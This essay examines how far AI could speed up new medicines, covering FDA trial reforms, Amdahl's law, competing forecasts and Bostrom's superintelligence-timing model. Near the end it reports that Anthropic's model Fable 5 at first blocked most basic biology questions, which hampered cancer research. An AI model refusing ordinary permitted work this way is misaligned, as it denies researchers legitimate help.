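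The FDA has taken a cautious first step with a pilot that opened to applications in September 2026. Companies in the pilot work with outside research institutions to prepare their first human trials, Wu (2026) reports in *FDA launches pilot program to speed up early US drug research*. The FDA reviews parts of each application as they arrive and still makes the final decision. In November its acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, said interest was strong, according to RAPS's *Acting FDA commissioner touts strong interest in early-stage trial pilot*. It is too soon to know how much time the pilot will save.

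### The FDA's AI pilot

The FDA has also proposed a pilot to test AI in early trials (*AI-Enabled Optimization of Early-Phase Clinical Trials Pilot Program*, 2026). The agency suggests using AI to find patients, choose when to raise the dose, watch for side effects and help decide whether a drug should move to Phase 2. Choosing doses better might be the most valuable use, since a wrong dose can ruin a large trial later.

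When the FDA asked for comments in April, it had not decided how to judge the pilot's success. Its suggested measures included the time between Phase 1 and Phase 2, which a short pilot could track, and whether better early decisions reduce failures in late trials. The second is more important, but measuring it would take years and require many drugs. Al-Faruque (2026), in *FDA asked to clarify AI pilot objectives for early-phase clinical trials*, reports that companies and academics asked for clearer goals and measures.

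People also disagree about how much companies should reveal about their AI. Delaney (2026), of the US Chamber of Commerce, says companies should not have to disclose their AI's code or private training data, and that summaries of how it was tested can build enough trust. Epstein and Niazi, writing for the Petrie-Flom Center, want FDA reviewers to see a model's training data, assumptions and known failures. Their position seems stronger when a model's advice determines a person's dose. The FDA already reviews manufacturing trade secrets without publishing them, and it could treat an AI's training data the same way.

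### One confirmatory trial or two

For decades, the FDA normally expected two successful large trials before it approved a drug, although since 1997 Congress has allowed it to rely on one trial with supporting evidence. In February 2026, Makary and Vinay Prasad, then a senior FDA official, announced that one trial would become the default, according to Clinical Supply Leader's *The "Super-Pivotal" Trial And Clinical Supply*. The agency published draft guidance in June.

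FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026) describes two main ways to rely on a single trial. A company can combine the trial with strong supporting evidence, such as successful trials of the same drug in a closely related disease or successful trials of similar approved drugs. Without such evidence, the trial itself must be highly persuasive, and evidence from early trials can support it. A persuasive trial would normally measure an important outcome, such as death or permanent harm, and give consistent results in different groups of patients.

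The change will probably save more money than time. Companies often run their two large trials side by side, so dropping one may not shorten Phase 3 much. It does save time when both trials compete for the same patients, as they often do in rare diseases.

A second trial also protects against luck. By the usual standard, a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of appearing to work in a single trial. How many approved drugs would be useless depends on how many of the drugs entering the trial work:

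| Share of drugs that work | Successes among 1,000 drugs that work | Successes among 1,000 drugs that are useless |
|---|---|---|
| 55%, after passing Phase 2 | 495 | 11 |
| 15%, without Phase 2 | 135 | 21 |

Each row starts with 1,000 drugs and assumes that a trial detects 90% of those that work. After Phase 2, about 2% of the drugs that pass would be useless. Without Phase 2, the figure would be about 14%. It would therefore be much riskier to skip Phase 2 and also rely on a single Phase 3 trial than to do either alone. The FDA makes a similar point in its draft and may demand stronger statistical evidence when scientists understand little about the disease or how the drug works.

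Relying on a single trial also increases the risk from practical mistakes. In an example from Clinical Supply Leader, a problem such as badly stored medicine has a 4% chance of ruining a trial's data. With two independent trials, the chance of losing both is 0.16%.

The rules could still change. The June guidance is a draft, and both officials who announced the policy have left their posts. In December the health secretary, Robert Kennedy, announced another change of acting commissioner, according to RAPS's *This Week at FDA*. European regulators have accepted single trials since 2001, but only when the results are exceptionally convincing. In September 2026 their leaders argued against making one trial the default, so a company that wants to sell its drug in both the US and Europe may still need a second trial or a larger first one.

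## How much sooner could new medicines arrive, and should that affect how fast AI is built?

Suppose a new medicine takes 12 years: four of discovery, one of animal testing, six of human trials and one of review by a regulator. If AI made discovery instant, the medicine would still take eight years, so the whole process would be only 1.5 times as fast.

This is an example of Amdahl's law. The computer scientist Gene Amdahl pointed out in 1967 that extra processors speed up only the parts of a program that can run side by side. As a formula:

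overall speed-up = total time ÷ (time for the unchanged parts + old time for the faster part ÷ its own speed-up)

If discovery became ten times as fast, the overall speed-up would be 12 ÷ (8 + 4 ÷ 10) ≈ 1.4, close to the limit of 1.5.

| Change | Discovery | Animal tests | Trials | Review | Total | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 years | 1 year | 6 years | 1 year | 12 years | – |
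| Discovery ten times as fast | 0.4 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 8.4 | 1.4 |
| Instant discovery | 0 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 8 | 1.5 |
| Instant discovery and two-year trials | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 |

Faster trials become more valuable as AI speeds up the earlier steps. Cutting trials from six years to two would make the original 12-year process 1.5 times as fast. If discovery were already instant, the same cut would shorten the process from eight years to four, making it twice as fast.

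Amdahl's law treats the steps as separate, but in medicine they are not entirely separate. Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, describes a scientific problem as a pie chart of the things that slow it down, such as a need for insight, routine labour or experiments, but warns that these aren't independent. For example, a better-designed drug may need a smaller trial.

In Benjamin Jones's model, AI's effect on a field depends on the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them and how strong the bottlenecks are (Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*). Suppose AI does a third of the work and is 1,000 times as productive as people. If nothing can make up for the slow two-thirds, research goes about 1.5 times as fast. If additional work by AI can partly replace the slow work, the gain could be much larger. Under one common assumption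 in economics, it would be tenfold, the cube root of 1,000.

### Waiting for one drug and waiting for a cure

AI could increase the number of new drugs that arrive each year even if each drug still took as long to develop. Suppose that from 2030 AI let companies start five times as many drug programmes, each as likely to succeed as before, and someone paid for all the trials. If testing and review took eight years, patients would see no extra drugs until 2038. After that, 250 new drugs might arrive each year instead of 50.

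Patients with a particular disease are waiting for one drug that works, and failures can make the wait much longer. At Chancellor's success rate of 6.7%, about 14 drugs fail for each one that succeeds. If researchers tried one drug at a time, with each failure taking four years and the successful drug taking eight, the average wait would be 14 × 4 + 8 = 64 years, even if discovering each drug candidate took no time.

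Testing drugs side by side helps a great deal. Ten drugs tested at once would have a 50% chance of producing at least one success, and 33 would have a 90% chance. But this assumes that the drugs fail for unrelated reasons. If all 33 act on the same wrong target, they will probably all fail, and researchers will have to start again.

Raising the success rate to one in two would cut the average number of failures to one and the wait to 4 + 8 = 12 years, even if researchers still tried one drug at a time. For a disease with no treatment, better knowledge of which drugs will work could therefore save far more time than faster discovery.

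The treatment of childhood leukaemia shows why some trials have to be run one after another. In the early 1960s, fewer than one in ten children with the most common form survived for five years, compared with about nine in ten today. Much of the improvement came from a long series of trials in which doctors tried different doses and combinations of drugs, using many drugs that were already available by the 1970s. They had to follow the children for years to learn which changes prevented relapses. An AI might have chosen better combinations and needed fewer trials, but it would still have had to wait for the results of each one.

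### What the forecasters assume

Amodei predicts that powerful AI will deliver 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years. He bases this on a guess that AI could increase the rate of major discoveries at least tenfold. The 5 to 10 years start once powerful AI exists, which he thought in 2024 could happen as early as 2026.

He is very sceptical about 100 years of progress in one year. Some discoveries depend on earlier ones, experiments take time, and researchers need a certain number of attempts to learn things they can't work out by logic. Too much would have to go right the first time, including animal experiments and the design of new laboratory equipment. But he is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, because many projects could run at once.

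Amodei's forecast for medicines depends heavily on how long each attempt takes. He assumes about a year per drug and "a few tries", which would fit easily into ten years. If each attempt took eight years, there would be time for only one. Laboratory biology might still make decades' worth of progress in those ten years, but most of the resulting medicines would reach patients afterwards.

Demis Hassabis said in 2025 that curing all disease was "within reach, maybe within the next decade or so", as Dattani and Trefethen report. If testing and review still took eight years, researchers would need to find nearly all the cures by about 2027.

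Dattani is more cautious and quotes the biologist Claus Wilke. He recalls that papers made it seem that scientists had solved several problems in protein design by 2003, but researchers are still working on them more than 20 years later. Wilke thinks AI has succeeded in unusually favourable areas, with plenty of data, and that these successes are a poor guide to the rest of biology.

Another of Dattani's examples partly supports the optimists. In the 1990s, scientists testing xanomeline for Alzheimer's disease noticed that it reduced hallucinations, but they shelved it because it also caused vomiting and stomach pain. Other researchers later combined it with trospium, an existing drug that blocks its effects outside the brain, and the FDA approved the combination for schizophrenia in 2024. Trials account for only part of this delay of more than 25 years. If an AI had suggested the combination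 in 2000, the treatment might have arrived many years sooner, even if no trial had been faster.

Emilia Javorsky, a physician at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against a race to build superintelligence, doubts that a lack of intelligence is the main obstacle. In *How AI Can, and Can't, Cure Cancer*, Javorsky (2026) cites estimates that medical knowledge doubled every 50 years in the 1950s and every 73 days by 2020, with little effect on cancer deaths or drug approvals. In the Center for Humane Technology interview *Why Superintelligence Won't Cure Cancer*, she adds that there are already more scientists than laboratories can support. *How AI could slow scientific progress* similarly argues that the number of scientific papers doubles every 12 years without necessarily bringing faster progress.

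These figures are weaker evidence than they seem. The 73-day estimate was a projection from 2011, and the number of publications is a poor measure of how much anyone understands. The American cancer death rate has fallen by about a third since 1991, partly because fewer people smoke, and the FDA now approves roughly twice as many new drugs a year as it did in the 2000s. Amodei's claim is also about exceptional researchers, since he thinks a very small number of people make most major discoveries. Even if there are too many ordinary scientists, more exceptional ones could still be useful.

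Javorsky's argument about data, which resembles Koller's, is stronger. AlphaFold learned from known protein structures, but nobody has comparable records of how cancers develop in people. She also points out that COVID-19 vaccines are a poor guide to how fast a cancer trial could go, because COVID-19 symptoms appear within days, while trials in cancer or Alzheimer's disease often follow patients for five or six years.

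In *F Cancer*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus agrees with much of Javorsky's essay and rejects Amodei's prediction that lifespans could double. But he thinks she underestimates the benefit of better algorithms. In his view, today's AI systems are not good enough at reasoning about chemistry and biology.

| Who disagrees | What they disagree about |
|---|---|
| Amodei and Teslo | How much a better drug can shorten a trial |
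| Amodei and Javorsky | Whether medicine mainly lacks excellent researchers, or data and working institutions |
| Hassabis and Wilke | Whether AI's success with proteins will carry over to the rest of biology |
| Javorsky and Marcus | How much medicine needs better AI methods |

Some disagreements are also about what counts as a cure. Eric Kelsic, who runs the gene therapy company Dyno Therapeutics, told Transformer that AI would not cure cancer but would be a critical part of how people cure all disease. Cancer is more than 200 diseases, so AI could help cure several of them and still fall far short of what Hassabis described.

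### Factories and health systems

Patients still have to wait after a medicine is approved. In Dattani and Trefethen's podcast, Trefethen says that people who expect progress to remain slow worry about side effects, the cost of trials, manufacturing and health systems, as well as discovery.

AI can already help with side effects and trial paperwork, but manufacturing is harder to speed up when a treatment contains living cells. CAR-T therapies such as Carvykti can cost more than $400,000, partly because each batch is made from a single patient's own immune cells. Javorsky thinks AI could find cheaper ways to make them. Trefethen is more hopeful about pills, because companies already know how to make most of them very cheaply.

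Some useful drugs never reach the market because companies can't make enough money from them. For example, doctors try to use new antibiotics sparingly so that bacteria don't become resistant, which keeps sales low. A more intelligent AI could design another antibiotic, but a government or charity might have to pay for it.

Amodei argues that medicines usually reach people once they exist. That is true of many vaccines, but medicines often take a long time to spread. Sofosbuvir, a hepatitis C drug, went on sale in 2013, yet the World Health Organization estimates that only about a fifth of people with the disease had been treated by the end of 2022. Many people with hepatitis C did not know they were infected.

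Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue in *Medical AI isn't the bottleneck to medical progress* that the main obstacle to progress is a world economy too small to support transformative medical innovation, and that medical research matters less. Their company, Mechanize, aims to automate work throughout the economy, so they have a commercial interest in this view. A richer world could pay for more trials and hospitals, but it would still have to wait for a five-year trial to finish.

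### Does slow testing make delay less costly?

About 170,000 people die every day, according to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). If advanced AI could prevent many of these deaths, delaying it would lead to more deaths. The Center for Humane Technology says the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra has compared such AI to 24th-century technology crashing down on 21st-century society.

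A fixed delay for testing does little by itself to weaken the case for building AI quickly. If AI could find a cancer cure in 2030 and testing took eight years, patients would get the cure in 2038. If the AI arrived two years later, they would get it in 2040. That two-year loss would be the same however long testing took.

Cancer kills almost 10 million people a year worldwide, so a two-year delay to a complete cure would result in nearly 20 million more deaths. If AI could prevent only a fifth of cancer deaths, the same delay would result in about four million. If AI also had only a one-in-four chance of achieving that, the expected number would be about one million. Doubts about whether AI will produce cures, or how good they will be, therefore weaken the case for building AI quickly much more than doubts about how quickly trials can run.

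The cost of delay can also be smaller if something else holds up the cure or replaces part of the AI's work:

| Situation | Cure if AI arrives in 2030 | Cure if AI arrives in 2032 | Years lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing takes eight years in both cases | 2038 | 2040 | 2 |
| Researchers use the extra time to cut testing to six years | 2038 | 2038 | 0 |
| Other trials need all the suitable patients until 2035 | 2043 | 2043 | 0 |
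| A less advanced AI finds the same drug in 2031 | 2038 | 2039 | 1 |

The second row favours delay only if the delay itself leads to faster testing. Governments could reform trials while AI companies continued at full speed, and patients would then get the cure in 2036. The third row supports Javorsky's view that patients are a scarce resource. If a shortage of patients held up every promising drug, building AI sooner would do little to speed up cures until hospitals could run more trials.

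The fourth row matters because a slower path to superintelligence need not delay specialised medical AI. Developers could continue to build models that design proteins or read scans, as Javorsky wants. This would preserve more of the medical benefit if specialised tools can do most of the research than if curing disease requires the general scientific ability that Amodei describes.

### Pierson's choice

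Emma Pierson, a computer scientist at Berkeley whom Amodei once mentored, has personal reasons to want faster progress. In The Atlantic's *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast* (2026), Pierson, who is 35, writes that she carries a mutation that gives her a one-in-four chance of developing breast cancer by age 40. Her mother, who has the same mutation, developed breast cancer at 45. A few weeks before Pierson wrote the essay, surgeons removed Pierson's ovaries to lower her risk of cancer.

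She nevertheless hopes that superhuman AI will arrive later. She doubts it will cure cancer soon, and writes that most AI experts in a survey she advised also expect slower progress than the heads of AI companies do. She also thinks researchers have yet to make full use of the AI they have. She would welcome more powerful AI if its only effect were to cure cancer, but she believes companies are moving too fast to make sure its wider effects are good.

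Slow trials matter more to Pierson's own choice than to the general argument. If AI found a preventive drug in 2030 and testing took eight years, she would be about 47 when the drug became available, older than her mother was at diagnosis. A two-year delay in the AI might make little difference to her, but it could matter a great deal to a woman who is now 20.

"I will wait a little longer for a cure," she writes, in a passage that Transformer quotes. She can accept that risk for herself, but other patients might choose differently. Moving faster raises the same problem, because a dangerous AI could also harm people who never agreed to the risk.

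Pierson's account of Anthropic's model Fable 5 shows that haste can also hinder medical research. Anthropic feared that people might use the model to develop biological weapons, so at first it blocked most basic biology questions. This made Fable 5 less useful for cancer research than earlier, weaker models. The company described the restriction as temporary. With more time to prepare, it might have been able to block dangerous requests without stopping so much legitimate work.

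### Money and data

Javorsky's other objection to the promise of a cure is that money spent on superintelligence could do more good elsewhere. She compares the $540 billion of private spending on superintelligence projected for 2026 with the US National Cancer Institute's 2025 budget of $7.2 billion. Her interviewer, Tristan Harris, suggests redirecting a third of the AI spending to uses such as medical data and specialised tools. That would be $180 billion, or 25 times the institute's budget.

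The comparison shows how little governments spend on cancer research, but it doesn't show that AI is taking the money. Investors fund data centres because they expect to profit from many uses of AI. If governments slowed AI down, those investors might buy property or government bonds instead of funding cancer laboratories. Javorsky also reports that biotechnology's share of investment has fallen to a 20-year low. Some investment may have moved from biotechnology to AI, but high interest rates and disappointing drug trials could also have caused the fall.

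Her proposal to collect better data is useful whether AI advances quickly or slowly. UK Biobank has followed 500,000 people for about 20 years, collecting health records, detailed scans and blood measurements. Researchers have used its data to look for signs of Alzheimer's disease years before diagnosis. If another country waits until powerful AI arrives to begin such a study, the data will still take years to collect. Starting now would reduce that delay, and the data would help patients even if superintelligence never arrives.

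### Bostrom's timing model

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. Operating now might kill the patient, but waiting for a better surgeon is also dangerous. In his paper, he asks what would be best for people alive today.

He assumes that people have an average of 40 years left to live. With superintelligence, medicine might keep everyone's risk of death as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, launching it increases average life expectancy when:

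(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true whenever the risk x is below about 97%, but that threshold assumes a huge medical gain. If superintelligence extended average remaining life only from 40 years to 60, the highest acceptable risk would fall to 33%.

If slow trials delayed the new treatments until ten years after a successful launch, the acceptable risk would fall only from 97% to 96%. At the death rate in Bostrom's model, about 22% of people alive at the launch would die before they could benefit, which would reduce average life expectancy after the launch from 1,400 years to about 1,100.

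The choice between launching now and never launching leaves out the option of waiting while researchers make AI safer. In Bostrom's basic model of this choice, it is best to launch once the risk of catastrophe has fallen to:

(death rate before launch − death rate after) ÷ (death rate before launch + rate at which the risk falls)

Suppose the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, which is a continuous rate of 0.105. A constant death rate of 0.025 a year gives people an average of 40 more years, and a rate of about 0.0007 gives them 1,400. The acceptable risk is therefore (0.025 − 0.0007) ÷ (0.025 + 0.105), or about 19%. Researchers would reduce the risk to that level after about eight months. If medicines took ten years to arrive after launch, the best wait would be only about a month longer.

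The assumed death rate matters much more. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or 0.75% of the world's population. That is less than a third of the 2.5% in the model, which is too high for the next few years because most people alive today are young and will not die for decades. At 0.75%, the acceptable risk would fall to 6%, and the best wait would rise from eight months to about 11 years. The actual best wait would be somewhat shorter, because the death rate among people alive today will rise as they age.

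Bostrom also tries more complicated models, including one in which safety research speeds up once researchers can study the finished system. In many of these, the best course is to develop the technology quickly, then pause for a few months or years before using it widely. He summarises this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", but says the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. The analysis also leaves out the interests of future generations. Including them would probably favour a longer wait, because extinction would prevent all their lives, while a delay would only postpone the benefits.

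In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls the case for speeding up AI abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom's model suggests that older people should usually prefer an earlier AI launch because they have less time to wait, but Häggström, who is 58, worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65.

Slow trials are also one of Bostrom's reasons for keeping pauses short. He expects that medicines designed by AI just short of superintelligence would take so long to test and distribute that people would keep dying at much the same rate during a pause. But if it became clear that a treatment would soon slow ageing by 90%, most people could accept a much longer wait for superintelligence. Bostrom suggests that a 50-year delay might then cause no more deaths than a delay of less than ten years would today.
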